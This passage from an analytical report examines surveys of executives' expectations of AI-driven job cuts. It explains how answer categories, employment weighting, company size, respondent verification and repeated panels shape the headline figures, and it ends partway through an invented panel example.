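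A simple model shows how bold. Suppose that each job has a 0.1% chance of disappearing because of AI over two years, independently of the others. In a company with N employees, the chance that at least one job disappears is:

chance = 1 − (1 − 0.001)ᴺ

| Employees | Expected jobs lost | Chance of losing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 99% |

If every company in a survey had 5,000 employees, 99% of the executives could truthfully say they expected some reduction even if AI were removing only one job in a thousand. Mercer's executives may expect far larger cuts, but a share already at 99% can hardly rise if expectations get worse.

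### One per cent of jobs, one level of staff or the whole company

Mercer's 99% is far higher than the result of a spring 2026 Corporate Board Member poll, in which 16% of 109 CEOs and directors expected AI to bring a net reduction within a year. A net figure excludes companies that expect to make up for their cuts elsewhere. The shorter period explains only a little of the gap, since a 16% chance each year comes to about 29% over two years, still 70 points below Mercer's result. The polls also asked different people, but that difference would have to be enormous to produce a gap of that size. Most of the gap probably comes from counting any reduction instead of a net one.

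The Conference Board's survey, published in November 2026, covered the same two years as Mercer's, and its results fall between those of the other two surveys. Of its 775 leaders, 39% expected AI to reduce full-time employment slightly and 5% expected it to increase headcount. The other 56% gave a different answer, which would include no change and deeper cuts. Leaders who thought AI would remove a few jobs and create as many could answer that headcount would stay the same, but they would have to say yes to a question about "some reduction".

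Teneo, a firm that advises chief executives, found that 67% of CEOs said AI was increasing their entry-level headcount. This can be consistent with the 5% because Teneo asked about only one level of staff. The CEO of a software company that was hiring 150 graduates to work with AI tools and cutting 200 middle managers and support staff could report rising entry-level headcount while expecting a smaller company. The two results are also about a year apart, since Teneo began its survey on 14 October 2025, according to Market Realist's *New poll reveals CEOs are hopeful about AI's positive impact*.

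A CEO's answer may also depend on how far along the company's AI project is. In Teneo's survey, 68% of CEOs planned to spend more on AI in 2026, but only 16% of those at companies with revenue of $10 billion or more thought the quick returns that investors wanted were realistic. A company still waiting for returns is paying people to build and test its systems, so its CEO could report that AI was adding junior staff that autumn and expect it to reduce headcount two years later.

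Even for entry-level jobs, though, the surveys disagree. Oliver Wyman Forum found that the share of CEOs reducing junior roles had risen from 17% to 43% in a year. If the same CEOs had answered both surveys, at least 10% would have had to say that AI was increasing entry-level headcount and that they were cutting junior roles. Both could be true of a company that is cutting junior roles in one country and adding them in another, or that would have cut more without AI. More likely, the two surveys reached different CEOs and asked them different things. Teneo asked about the effect of AI, which its CEOs were about to spend more on, while Oliver Wyman Forum asked about changes to the workforce, whatever the cause.

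## Turning answers into a percentage of jobs

Like KPMG's surveys, Deloitte's October 2026 poll of British CFOs leaves out the size of the cuts that executives expect. In the poll, 52% of the CFOs expected AI to cut headcount over the next year, so The Straits Times began its report by describing many large businesses as "ready to replace staff" with AI.

Suppose that all the companies were the same size and the other 48% expected no change. If each of the 52% cut 1% of its jobs, the companies together would lose 0.52% of their jobs. If each cut 10%, they would lose 5.2%. To get from a share of executives to a share of jobs, a researcher needs the size of each expected change as well:

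average change in jobs = sum of (share giving each answer × size of the change)

Most polls of executives don't ask about size, but several central banks do.

### The same question in four countries

*Firm Data on AI* has the largest set of such answers from winter 2025–26. For it, Yotzov and colleagues added the same AI questions to four existing company surveys.

| | United States | United Kingdom | Germany | Australia | All four |
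|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | Atlanta Fed | Bank of England | Bundesbank | Macquarie University | |
| Fieldwork | November 2025 | November 2025 to January 2026 | January 2026 | 1 to 8 December 2025 | |
| Companies | About 1,000 | About 1,900 | About 2,500 | 602 | Nearly 6,000 |
| AI's effect on jobs, past three years | −0.09% | −0.14% | +0.07% | +0.32% | 0.00% |
| Expected effect on jobs, next three years | −1.19% | −1.36% | −0.06% | +0.05% | −0.68% |
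| Expected effect on sales per employee, next three years | +2.25% | +1.86% | +0.87% | +0.92% | +1.44% |

(The British number of companies is roughly what remains of the total after subtracting the other three.)

Executives first answered a question about how AI had affected the number of employees in their business over the past three years, and then one about the next three. Each time they chose one of five answers:

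- an increase of more than 5%
- an increase of less than 5%
- no effect
- a decrease of less than 5%
- a decrease of more than 5%

The question is about the net difference the respondent thinks AI makes to headcount across the whole company, compared with what headcount would have been without AI. Suppose an executive expects a retailer with 1,000 employees to grow to 1,040 with AI, but thinks it would have grown to 1,060 without it. The executive should choose a decrease of less than 5%, even though the company is growing.

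Executives may not fully separate AI's effect on jobs from everything else. In the British data, companies that expected their workforce to grow faster in 2025 also expected AI to reduce jobs by less, even after adjusting for industry, size and pay. An extra 10 percentage points of expected growth went with an AI effect about half a percentage point less negative. Growing companies may find it easier to move people into new work, or their executives may be more optimistic in general.

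More than 90% of the answers about the past three years were "no effect". For the next three years, that share fell to 63%. Another 18% expected a small decrease and 8% a large one, while the remaining 11% expected AI to add jobs.

The share of companies expecting cuts is a poor guide to the size of the expected change in headcount. In Australia, for example, 16% of companies expected AI to reduce their workforce and another 16% expected an increase, and the average expected change was +0.05%. A headline saying that one in six Australian companies expected AI to cut jobs would have been accurate, even though executives expected no overall loss.

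### Working out the average by hand

To get an average from the five answers, Yotzov and colleagues gave each one a number. They counted a small change as 2.5%, a large change as 7.5% and "no effect" as zero. The four-country result then follows in a few steps:

1. Small cuts contribute 18% × −2.5 = −0.45 points.
2. Large cuts contribute 8% × −7.5 = −0.60 points.
3. Together, the cuts come to −1.05 points.
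4. The published average is −0.68%, so the expected gains must add back about 0.37 points. They would do so if about 9% of answers were small gains and 2% were large ones, since 9% × 2.5 + 2% × 7.5 = 0.375.

Among the 26% who expected a decrease, the average cut is 1.05 ÷ 0.26, or about 4%. That would mean 40 fewer jobs over three years in a company of 1,000 people.

The same arithmetic shows that 52% of companies, Deloitte's figure, could cut jobs in a year when total headcount falls by less than 0.5%. The British panel's −1.36% over three years is a fall of about 0.45% a year. If 52% of companies made cuts and the rest made no change, those making cuts would have to shed an average of 0.9% of their jobs to produce that fall, or 45 jobs in a company of 5,000. Deloitte polled different companies at a later date, so its CFOs may well have had larger cuts in mind.

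The 2.5% is a natural choice, because it lies halfway between zero and 5%. The 7.5% has less behind it. "More than 5%" has no upper limit and therefore no midpoint, and the researchers in effect treated the category as if it ran from 5% to 10%. An executive who expected AI to remove 30% of jobs would count as 7.5%. The average depends heavily on this choice:

| Number given to a cut of "more than 5%" | Contribution of large cuts | Four-country average |
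|---|---|---|
| −6% | −0.48 points | −0.56% |
| −7.5% (the published choice) | −0.60 points | −0.68% |
| −12% | −0.96 points | −1.04% |
| −20% | −1.60 points | −1.68% |

Treating large cuts as −12% instead of −7.5% lowers the average by 0.36 points and makes the expected job loss about 50% larger, even though the executives' answers are the same. Treating large gains as +12% too would raise the average by only about 0.09 points, because so few executives expected them.

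The paper's 90% confidence intervals for its averages account for chance in who answered, but not for the possibility that 7.5% is the wrong value for the top category. Most executives in that category may have been thinking of 6% or 8%, since large changes in headcount are rarer than small ones, or a few may have been thinking of 40%. The five categories can't distinguish between these cases, but asking for a number would. The American executives could probably have given one, because the Atlanta Fed regularly asks them for a range of possible outcomes for next year's sales and employment, with a probability for each.

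### Whose answer counts for how much

A percentage of companies also differs from a percentage of jobs because companies differ in size. If one company with 10,000 employees expects a cut of 7.5% and nine companies with 100 employees each expect no change, the simple average of the ten answers is −0.75%. But together the companies would lose 750 of their 10,900 jobs, or 6.9%.

Employment weighting deals with this by counting each company's answer in proportion to its number of employees. Yotzov and colleagues weighted the American, British and German answers this way but left the Australian ones unweighted. So the "63% of all firms" that expected no effect means something closer to "companies employing 63% of the workers".

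The four-country average weights each country by its number of responses. Calculated from the rounded company numbers in the table, it comes to about −0.65%, near the published −0.68%. About 42% of the responses came from Germany, where the expected effect was close to zero, but Germany has only about 18% of the four countries' workers. Roughly 160 million people work in the United States, 46 million in Germany, 34 million in the United Kingdom and 15 million in Australia. Weighting by those numbers instead would give an average of about −0.9%.

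This matters for the best-known figure from the research, that executives expect about 1.75 million fewer jobs by 2028. In the February 2026 version, Yotzov and colleagues calculated it by multiplying the 0.7% by the "over 250 million people in employment" in the four countries. Applying each country's percentage to its own workers instead gives about 2.4 million fewer jobs, including 1.9 million in the United States.

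Another objection is that the total counts too many workers. The 250 million appears to include government employees and the self-employed, whose jobs company executives can't forecast, and the British survey covers only businesses with at least ten employees. The United States has about 135 million private-sector employees outside farming. Applying the American 1.19% to them gives 1.6 million jobs instead of 1.9 million.

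The 1.75 million figure is a reasonable indication of scale but a poor basis for anything more exact. It counts effects attributed to AI, not people executives expected to lose their jobs, and total employment could rise over the same period.

### Fewer new hires

British companies that expected AI to lower their headcount thought about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring less and the rest from more existing employees leaving. The Bank of England put the question to half of its January 2026 respondents, a sixth of the British sample, and only to those among them who expected a reduction. Probably fewer than 200 executives answered, so the two-thirds figure is approximate.

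At the British average, a company of 1,000 people would have about 14 fewer employees after three years, nine of them because it hired less. If 150 people normally leave each year, the company would usually hire about 450 replacements over that period. Hiring 441 instead would attract no attention and require no layoff notices.

Danish payroll records are consistent with this. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) found that employment at companies that adopted AI early fell below its earlier trend through reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

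### How much of the gain becomes fewer jobs

Executives in the four countries also differed in how much they expected higher productivity to reduce headcount rather than raise sales. British executives expected sales per employee to rise by 1.86% and jobs to fall by 1.36%, so nearly three-quarters of the productivity gain would correspond to lower headcount. The proportion was about half in the United States and 7% in Germany.

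Yotzov and colleagues suggest that stricter labour regulation may explain the small effects in Germany and Australia. That fits Germany, where few companies expected any change. It fits Australia less well, because as many companies there expected gains as losses, and rules that discourage cuts would not obviously produce that balance.

Among British industries, executives in wholesale and retail expected AI to cut jobs the most, by 2.0%, followed by those in hotels and restaurants, at 1.8%. Executives in information and communications expected the biggest rise in sales per employee, 2.8%, but only a 1.3% fall in jobs. Those in hotels and restaurants expected sales per employee to rise by just 1.2%. Combined with the 1.8% fall in jobs, this puzzlingly implies that AI would reduce their total sales by about 0.6%.

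Few restaurant owners would buy software to sell fewer meals, though some may expect to lose customers to competitors that use AI better. Executives in these industries may also have been planning to employ fewer people for other reasons, such as labour costs, and partly blamed AI. Broad answer categories could add to the mismatch, because a company that expected a 4% rise in productivity and a 1% fall in jobs would count as expecting a 2.5% change in both.

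### What the estimate leaves out

Leaving out companies that have not yet opened could matter a good deal. Yotzov and colleagues note that since 2021 Americans have started many more businesses likely to employ people each year than they did before the pandemic.

The researchers also didn't ask executives to predict the effects of productivity gains making people richer. If AI lowers the price of insurance, households have more money left for holidays or house repairs, and hotels and builders need more staff. Higher wages and profits can have the same effect. In their February version, the researchers wrote that new companies alone could make the net effect on jobs smaller or even positive.

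The estimate also misses some job losses, a problem the paper doesn't discuss. An executive is unlikely to forecast that a competitor's AI will put the company out of business, and if one did, the loss of every job would count as a 7.5% loss. A bank that replaces an outside call centre with software may report no effect on its own headcount, while the call centre's managers don't yet know they will lose the contract.

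### What companies spend, and whom they expect to hire

In March 2026, the Atlanta Fed surveyed its American panel again, asking executives what their companies spent on AI in 2025 and planned to spend in 2026, including software, subscriptions, hardware, training and support from IT staff. *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports an employment-weighted average of $1,358 per employee for 2025 and $2,068 for 2026, a rise of about 50%. Multiplying the 2026 figure by the number of private-sector employees outside farming gives about $280 billion.

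A few companies account for much of this spending. More than half of respondents expected to spend no more than $200 per employee in 2026, while the top tenth planned to spend at least $2,800. Barrero and colleagues therefore winsorised the data, replacing answers above the 99th percentile with the value at that percentile. Without this step, the 2026 average would be $3,108 per employee, and the national total would be about $420 billion.

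Extreme answers can also distort the headcount average, but their effect is harder to see. Executives gave their spending in dollars, so the researchers could see the largest answers, limit their influence, and publish the average with and without that limit. For headcount, executives could choose "more than 5%", and the survey did not record how much more.

Spending also varied by industry. Firms in professional and business services, which include law, accounting and consulting, expected to spend $3,470 per employee in 2026, up 74% from 2025. Manufacturers spent $672 per employee in 2025 and planned to spend nearly $900 in 2026.

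In the same survey, executives forecast how AI would affect their hiring over the next 12 months, separately for workers with and without college degrees:

| Companies | Workers with degrees | Workers without degrees |
|---|---|---|
| All industries | −0.8% | −1.1% |
| Professional and business services | | −1.8% |
| Manufacturing | −1.0% | |
| Retail and wholesale trade | −1.2% | |

The table gives the industry figures that Barrero and colleagues single out in their text. They describe the effect as concentrated among workers without degrees. That is strong wording for a gap of 0.3 points, especially since manufacturers and retailers expected larger reductions for graduates than companies did on average.

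It is also unclear what these are percentages of. The question was about "hiring levels", but the article discusses the answers under a heading about headcounts and calls the −0.8% a fall in demand for workers. If a company of 1,000 people normally hires 200 a year, a 1% cut in hiring means two fewer recruits, while a 1% cut in headcount means ten fewer employees.

If the answers describe changes in headcount, executives expected a loss of roughly 1% within a year, although in November the same panel had forecast a loss of only 1.2% over three years. If they describe changes in hiring, this company's headcount would fall by about 0.2% a year, or 0.6% over three years, which is half the November forecast. The hiring interpretation is safer because executives answered a question about hiring.

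Like the four-country paper, the study leaves out new companies and the extra demand that higher incomes create, so Barrero and colleagues consider their estimates "tilted to the downside." They report averages for spending and hiring but don't test whether the companies that spend most expect the largest job cuts.

The two averages can still be compared. If an employee costs a company $90,000 a year in pay and benefits, employing 1.2% fewer people would eventually save $1,080 a year per current employee, about half of the $2,068 per employee that the average company planned to spend on AI in 2026. The expected job cuts would not cover that spending, so companies would also need the higher sales per employee that their executives forecast. A company spending $200 per employee could recover the money by employing two or three fewer people per thousand.

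## Who answers: company size, job title and verified respondents

The Atlanta Fed surveys companies of all sizes, while KPMG surveys only those with annual revenue above $500 million. Their results would probably have differed even if both had asked the same question in the same week, because large companies expect AI to cut jobs and small ones, on average, expect it to add a few.

### Large and small companies in the CFO Survey

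The best evidence on company size comes from the CFO Survey, which Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta run every quarter among finance chiefs of US companies. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) used it to ask about AI. Between 11 November and 16 December 2025, 603 members of the survey's panel answered. By mid-January, so had another 145 finance executives reached through Nasdaq, Duke's alumni network and Financial Executives International, a professional association. Half of the companies had 118 employees or fewer, and 22% had at least 500, which the paper counts as large.

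The finance chiefs estimated the effect of their company's use of AI on total employment over the past 12 months and the next 12. They could choose "little to no change", or an increase or decrease of 1% to 5%, 5.1% to 10% or more than 10%. The researchers counted these ranges as changes of 3%, 7.5% and, it appears, 15%. A cut of more than 10% would therefore count for twice as much as in the four-country study, where no answer counted for more than 7.5%.

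| AI's effect on employment | 2025, reported | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with fewer than 500 employees | −0.01% | +0.08% |
| Companies with 500 or more | −0.01% | −0.70% |
| All companies, counted equally | About 0% | −0.1% |
| All companies, weighted to match the US economy | About 0% | −0.37% |

*How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (2026), the researchers' summary for the Richmond Fed, gives −0.8% for large companies, so accounts of the study may use either number.

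The difference between large and small companies' expectations comes entirely from those that invest in AI. Among these, the expected effect on 2026 employment was about 0.7 percentage points lower for every tenfold increase in the number of employees. Companies that weren't investing expected almost no effect, whatever their size. Baslandze and colleagues suggest that a large company has more kinds of jobs, and more people doing one narrow task, so AI is more likely to be able to replace some of them. It also has a bigger wage bill to cut. On a scale from 0 to 4, large companies rated lower labour costs 2.3 as a reason for investing in AI, compared with 1.9 for small companies.

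The researchers also asked the finance chiefs to describe, in their own words, the roles that AI had replaced or would replace. Half wrote that there were none, 6% were unsure and 44% described some replacement. Companies in that last group expected AI to lower their 2026 employment by only 0.55% on average, or five or six jobs in a company of 1,000. A journalist could accurately report that 44% of finance chiefs saw AI replacing staff, but readers would not learn how small the expected cuts were.

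### How weighting turns a gain into a loss

Suppose an economy has 90 small companies with 100 employees each and ten large ones with 900 each, so small companies make up 90% of firms and have half of the jobs. The small companies expect AI to raise their headcount by 0.2%, and the large ones expect it to lower theirs by 0.8%.

- Counting every company equally, the average is 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.8 = +0.1%.
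- Counting every job equally, it is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.3%.

The small companies add 18 jobs and the large ones lose 72, so the economy loses 54 of its 18,000 jobs. The first average correctly describes the typical company, but using it to forecast employment would give the wrong direction.

Baslandze and colleagues applied two weights to their sample to estimate the effect for the whole economy. The first matches the mix of companies to the US Census by industry and size. This greatly reduces the influence of large companies, which are 22% of the sample but fewer than one in 100 American employers. The second weights companies by employment, which restores that influence because large companies employ more than half of private-sector workers. With the first weight alone, the average would have been close to the small companies' +0.08%. Splitting jobs evenly between small and large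 companies gives −0.31%, close to the published −0.37%.

The researchers also capped the number of employees at the 95th percentile when they weighted the answers. The cap makes the estimate steadier, but it could make the expected loss look slightly too small if the very largest companies expect the deepest cuts.

### The March and May versions

In the abstract of the March 2026 version of their paper, Baslandze and colleagues reported "little evidence of near-term aggregate employment declines due to AI". In the abstract of the May revision, they wrote that companies on net anticipated "small near-term AI-driven aggregate employment declines". Both versions use the same answers from the winter, so the change in wording doesn't show that finance chiefs became gloomier in the spring.

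| | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 603 + 145 = 748 | 602 + 132 = 734 |
| End of main fieldwork | 16 December | 8 December |
| Companies with a known number of employees | 722 | 722 |
| Expected effect on US jobs in 2026 | −502,000 | −501,836 |
| 95% confidence interval for the loss | 78,000 to 925,000 | 262,000 to 741,000 |

The sample lost 14 responses, but the number of companies with usable employment data stayed at 722, so the missing responses had apparently never counted towards the main results. The weights follow the same description in both versions and the estimate is the same. Only the confidence interval changed, and the four industry estimates behind it show how:

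| Industry group | Expected change in jobs | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing and construction | −58,000 | ±67,000 |
| Low-skill services | −62,000 | ±148,000 |
| High-skill services | −271,000 | ±172,000 |
| Finance | −111,000 | ±37,000 |

Adding the four margins gives ±424,000, which matches the March interval. Taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives ±240,000, which matches the May interval. The March method in effect assumes that if the estimate for finance is too low by its full margin, the other three are too. The May method treats the four errors as independent, which makes more sense when different companies answered in each industry.

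Even the wider March interval excluded zero, so the data already pointed to a small decline. Baslandze and colleagues thank a journal editor and a referee in the May version, and the new wording may have resulted from that review. In the body of both versions, they write that they don't expect "meaningful reductions" in total employment. The two abstracts describe the same loss of about four jobs in every 1,000 in different words.

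### What a revenue threshold does to a CEO poll

Fewer than a quarter of the companies in the CFO Survey sample would qualify for KPMG's surveys, since three-quarters of those that gave a figure had revenue of $252 million or less. Many of KPMG's companies are far above its revenue threshold, and companies that big have the most jobs to cut. A survey with such a threshold should therefore give a more negative picture of AI's effect on jobs than a survey of the whole economy. This fits British data, in which Yotzov and colleagues found that larger companies expected AI to reduce employment more than smaller ones did, even after adjusting for industry, pay and other characteristics.

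In the invented economy, a poll of only the ten large companies would give a headcount change of −0.8%. Applied to all 18,000 jobs, that would be a loss of 144 jobs, nearly three times the true loss of 54.

A poll of large companies is useful because these companies employ so many people, but its results don't describe businesses or employers in general. KPMG also counts every CEO equally in its percentages. If the biggest companies are the most likely to plan cuts, the share of employees who work for a company planning cuts is higher than the share of CEOs who plan them.

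### What a finance chief sees

Job title, like company size, could affect the answers. Yotzov and colleagues found that CEOs in the United States and Britain use AI at work more often than CFOs and other senior executives do, and people who use a tool more may expect more from it. About 64% of respondents in the British panel are finance directors and only 14% are CEOs.

A rough comparison suggests that who answers has little effect on headcount forecasts. In November 2025 the Atlanta Fed's mixed panel of American executives expected AI to lower employment by 1.19% over three years, or about 0.4% a year. The finance chiefs, surveyed at about the same time, expected a 0.37% reduction in one year. The match may be partly coincidence, because the answer categories differed and executives may expect most of the cuts to come in the later years.

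Finance chiefs may also notice some jobs more than others. They expected the share of employees in routine clerical work to fall by 0.76 percentage points in 2026 and by 2.19 points by 2028, and the share in skilled technical roles to rise by 0.62 and 1.35 points. Clerical work made up 19% of the average company's workforce, so with total headcount unchanged, a drop of 2.19 points would remove roughly one clerical job in nine. In describing office and administrative jobs, the finance chiefs mentioned AI replacing them twice as often as AI improving them.

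CFOs know these jobs well because finance departments are full of them. The questionnaire gives "data entry, accounting" as its examples of routine work. A head of engineering or customer service might have named other roles.

The question about clerical work also doesn't mention AI. It asks for each type of job's share of the workforce now, in 12 months and in 36 months, so some of the expected decline may have other causes, such as ordinary software or outsourcing. But Baslandze and colleagues found that companies that had invested in AI or planned to do so expected the clerical share to fall 3.2 points more by 2028 than other companies did. That is good evidence that AI is part of the reason, although companies that buy AI may be the ones that were already reorganising their offices.

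### Impostors in paid panels

These findings assume that the respondents are executives. Many online polls recruit from paid panels, whose members earn small sums for completing surveys, and identify executives by asking for job titles. Some people lie to qualify. Yotzov and colleagues cite Jesse Chandler and Gabriele Paolacci's *Lie for a Dime* (2017), a study of paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, for impostor shares as high as 80%.

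Such a high share doesn't require many liars. If b is the share of panel members who really are executives, and f is the share of everyone else who falsely claim to be, then:

impostor share = f(1 − b) / (f(1 − b) + b)

Suppose that 1% of a 10,000-person panel are executives and all of them qualify for a survey. If only 4% of the other 9,900 falsely claim to be executives, the survey gets 100 real executives and 396 impostors, so about 80% of its respondents are impostors. The problem gets worse when pollsters want a rarer group, and chief executives of large companies are very rare.

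If 10% of the genuine executives in this panel expected AI to cut jobs and half of the impostors gave that answer, 42% of all respondents would appear to expect job cuts.

The 80% is an upper limit from a study of crowd workers and does not apply to every business poll. A fieldwork company that contacts executives by name or confirms where they work will let in far fewer impostors. But readers often can't tell which polls do this, because many pollsters publish the number of executives they surveyed without describing how they checked them.

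The central banks avoid the problem by choosing the respondents themselves. The Atlanta Fed finds potential panel members in public and commercial records, then has recruiters telephone them to confirm their position and company before they join. In Britain, a team at the University of Nottingham makes the calls for the Bank of England's panel. Researchers have also matched the British answers to the companies' published accounts and found that the sales and employment figures agreed closely.

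Neither panel pays its members, so an impostor would have no financial reason to join. Yotzov and colleagues think that American executives take part to share their views, keep up a relationship with the Federal Reserve and see the results, and perhaps out of civic duty.

### Who volunteers

Executives who choose to answer surveys are also a select group. In the *Internet Appendix* to the May version, Baslandze and colleagues report that the CFO Survey's panel has about 2,500 executives, so the 602 who answered the AI questions were 24% of it. The response rate was 45% among the roughly 1,330 who had taken part in at least one quarterly survey in 2024 or 2025.

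Weighting corrects for industry and size, but not for differences in outlook between CFOs who answered and CFOs of similar companies who didn't. If the 55% of active members who didn't respond expected an effect of −0.8%, the average for all active members would be about −0.6%. If they expected no effect, it would be about −0.2%. A CFO planning large layoffs might well have skipped a questionnaire on AI and jobs, but so might one whose company had no interest in AI.

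Yotzov and colleagues show, somewhat reassuringly, that sales and employment growth in the American and British panels has risen and fallen with the national figures over about ten years. But the researchers adjusted the panel data to have the same average and spread as the official series before comparing them. The comparison therefore shows that the panels track the timing of booms and recessions. It wouldn't reveal a panel whose members always grow a little faster than other companies, and it doesn't cover members' views on AI.

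An executive considering unannounced job cuts may answer more frankly in an anonymous survey, like EY's survey of CEOs, than in the Atlanta Fed's, which knows who its respondents are. On balance, verified panels are still the better source, because a frank answer has little value if nobody knows whether an executive gave it.

### Bosses and workers

In December 2025, Yotzov and colleagues asked about 3,000 paid workers in the United States the same questions about AI. They excluded the self-employed and anyone who failed attention checks, and weighted the rest by age, sex, education and earnings. These employees expected AI to raise employment at their companies by 0.5% over three years.

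In their abstract, the researchers compare the employees' +0.5% with the executives' −0.7%, but the executives' figure covers four countries. The American executives expected −1.2%, so the gap is 1.7 points. For a company of 10,000 people, the employees' forecast means about 50 more jobs and the American executives' forecast about 120 fewer.

| AI's expected effect over three years | US employees | US executives |
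|---|---|---|
| Employment | +0.5% | −1.2% |
| Sales per employee | +0.9% | +2.3% |
| Total sales (the sum of the two) | +1.4% | +1.1% |

The last row uses the rule of thumb linking output to headcount. The two groups expected AI to increase their company's sales by similar amounts but disagreed about how many people the company would need to produce those sales.

Experience with the tools doesn't explain this, since employees used AI at work for about 1.8 hours a week and American executives for 1.7. What each group knows about the company probably matters more. Executives see budgets and hiring plans, including unannounced ones. British executives expected most of the reduction to come from hiring less, which employees can't easily see. An accounts clerk may notice that nobody has replaced a retired colleague, but not that the same has happened in 40 other offices.

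Employees, on the other hand, know how much time the software saves and how much of it they spend correcting mistakes. Executives often learn this second-hand, and their productivity estimates are not always consistent with their other answers. The finance chiefs in the CFO Survey said that AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025, but their answers about revenue and employment imply a gain of only 0.6%. Baslandze and colleagues think the extra revenue will come later. The finance chiefs may also have overrated the tools, in which case some of the job cuts they expect will be hard to carry out.

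The employee sample included only people with jobs, so it left out anyone who had lost a job to AI and not found another.

Americans are much gloomier about AI's effect on jobs in the country than at their own employers. TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which 71% of Americans said AI would lead to fewer jobs. That figure is a share of people, while the +0.5% is an average change in jobs. The two beliefs are still hard to reconcile, because if AI adds jobs at the average existing company, total employment can fall only if enough companies close or too few new ones open.

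## How expectations moved from 2025 to 2026

The central banks' surveys of executives and the survey of American employees all took place between November 2025 and January 2026. They give a good picture of opinion at that time, but on their own they can't show whether opinion had changed. Measuring change requires asking the same kind of people the same question at least twice, and few surveys about AI and jobs had done so by late 2026.

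### The British panel

The best comparison comes from the UK Decision Maker Panel, the Bank of England's monthly survey of company executives. Between February and April 2025, British executives expected AI to reduce their companies' headcount by 0.8% over three years. When the Bank asked the same question between November 2025 and January 2026, they expected a 1.4% reduction. Yotzov and colleagues report the 0.8% figure in a footnote, and Britain is the only one of their four countries with an earlier figure.

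Sampling error is unlikely to explain the 0.6-point fall. Given how widely executives' answers varied in the four-country survey, chance would rarely move the average by more than about 0.2 points between two rounds of 1,900 companies. Weighting by employment makes the average more variable, because a few large employers count for so much, but even doubling the margin to about 0.4 points would not account for the fall.

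The same executives also raised their forecasts for productivity, and the two sets of answers together show more than the headcount figure alone.

| Expected effect of AI over three years, UK | February to April 2025 | November 2025 to January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales per employee | +1.5% | +1.9% |
| Employment | −0.8% | −1.4% |
| Total sales (the sum of the two) | +0.7% | +0.5% |

Expected job losses rose from about half of the expected productivity gain in the spring to nearly three-quarters by the winter. If the proportion had stayed at about half, a productivity gain of 1.9% would have come with a headcount effect of about −1.0%. So about 0.2 points of the drop in expected headcount correspond to a belief that AI would achieve more, and the other 0.4 to a belief that companies would use more of the gain to employ fewer people. The split is approximate because the inputs are rounded.

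### Other questions asked twice

Outside the central banks, a few organizations have repeated a survey question closely enough to compare the answers. KPMG has done so in its annual survey of US chief executives, and EY-Parthenon probably has in its worldwide survey. Accenture polled British business leaders twice, two years apart, according to The Star's *Half of UK executives think AI will mean fewer jobs* (2026). Oliver Wyman Forum asks CEOs each year how they are changing the mix of junior and senior staff.

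| Survey | Fieldwork | Question | Horizon | Earlier result | Later result | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Decision Maker Panel | Feb–Apr 2025; Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | AI's effect on the company's headcount | Three years | −0.8% | −1.4% | Yes |
| International survey of executives | Nov 2025–Jan 2026; summer 2026 | The same | Three years | −0.7% (four countries) | Little net effect (seven countries) | Not the overall average |
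| KPMG, US CEOs | Aug–Sept 2025; Aug–Sept 2026 | Reductions in some areas | Two to five years | 35% | 53% | Mostly |
| EY-Parthenon, worldwide | Probably late 2024; Nov–Dec 2025 | Lower headcount because of AI | 2026 in the later round | 46% | 24% | If the statement was the same |
| Accenture, UK leaders | About 2024; by April 2026 | Net job losses across the economy | Ten years | About a third | About half | Yes, but not about the leader's own company |
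| Oliver Wyman Forum, CEOs | A year apart, to 2026 | Fewer junior roles | Current plans | 17% | 43% | Yes, but not only because of AI |

The British panel and EY's survey moved in opposite directions during 2025, but the results may be consistent. EY's later figure covers one year, while the British one covers three. An executive who had expected cuts within months but found AI slower to install than promised could stop forecasting cuts for next year and still forecast the same or deeper cuts by 2028. EY's figure is also a share of CEOs, not an average size of change.

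In March 2026, Barrero and colleagues asked members of the American central-bank panel about hiring over the next 12 months instead of repeating the three-year question, so there is no second set of three-year answers from that spring.

### Seven countries in summer 2026

Barrero and colleagues also planned to update the international survey with help from additional central banks. In summer 2026 the project reached nearly 9,000 executives, adding Canada, Mexico and South Africa to the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Executives still reported essentially no net effect of AI on their headcount over the past three years, and they now expected little net effect over the next three as well. More than 40% expected a gain or a loss, but the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

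Set beside the −0.7% from the winter, this looks like a sharp turn towards optimism. Some of it probably comes from the new countries. Suppose that the American and British samples were as large as in the winter, about 1,000 and 1,900 companies, and that their forecasts had not changed at all. Suppose too that the other 6,100 or so executives expected exactly no effect on average. Counting each response equally, the overall figure would be:

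(1,000 × −1.19 + 1,900 × −1.36) ÷ 9,000 = −0.42%

The average would have improved by more than a quarter of a point even if no American or British executive had changed their mind. But at −0.4%, expected gains and losses would still not roughly cancel out, so either executives in those two countries had become less negative or those elsewhere had begun to expect gains. Only comparing each country's figure with its winter one can show which.

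The share expecting some effect probably rose by only a few points. In the winter, 37% of answers already predicted a change, with 26% expecting a loss and 11% a gain. If 42% did so in the summer, and the two sides were equal in number and expected changes of equal size, 21% would have expected a loss and 21% a gain. On those figures, expected losses became a little less common and expected gains nearly twice as common. Most of the disagreement behind the 40% already existed in the winter, but it was hidden by an average that leaned towards losses.

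The summer and winter results report productivity gains in different units. The summer figures are per year, 0.2% for the past three years and 0.6% for the next three, while the winter figures cover the whole three years. The summer forecast of 0.6% a year comes to about 1.8% over three years, which is higher than the winter forecast of 1.4%.

With headcount roughly unchanged, that gain implies that the executives surveyed in the summer expected, on average, about 1.8% more sales, compared with 0.8% in the winter forecasts. Planned spending on AI had hardly changed, at least in the United States, where companies still expected to spend about $2,000 per employee in 2026.

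### New opinions or new respondents

Because some companies appear in both rounds of a panel, researchers can tell revised beliefs from a change in who answered. An invented panel of 100 companies, 60 of which answer twice, could produce exactly the British result:

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| 60 companies that answered both times | −0.8% | −1.0% |
| 40 companies that answered only the first time | −0.8% | |
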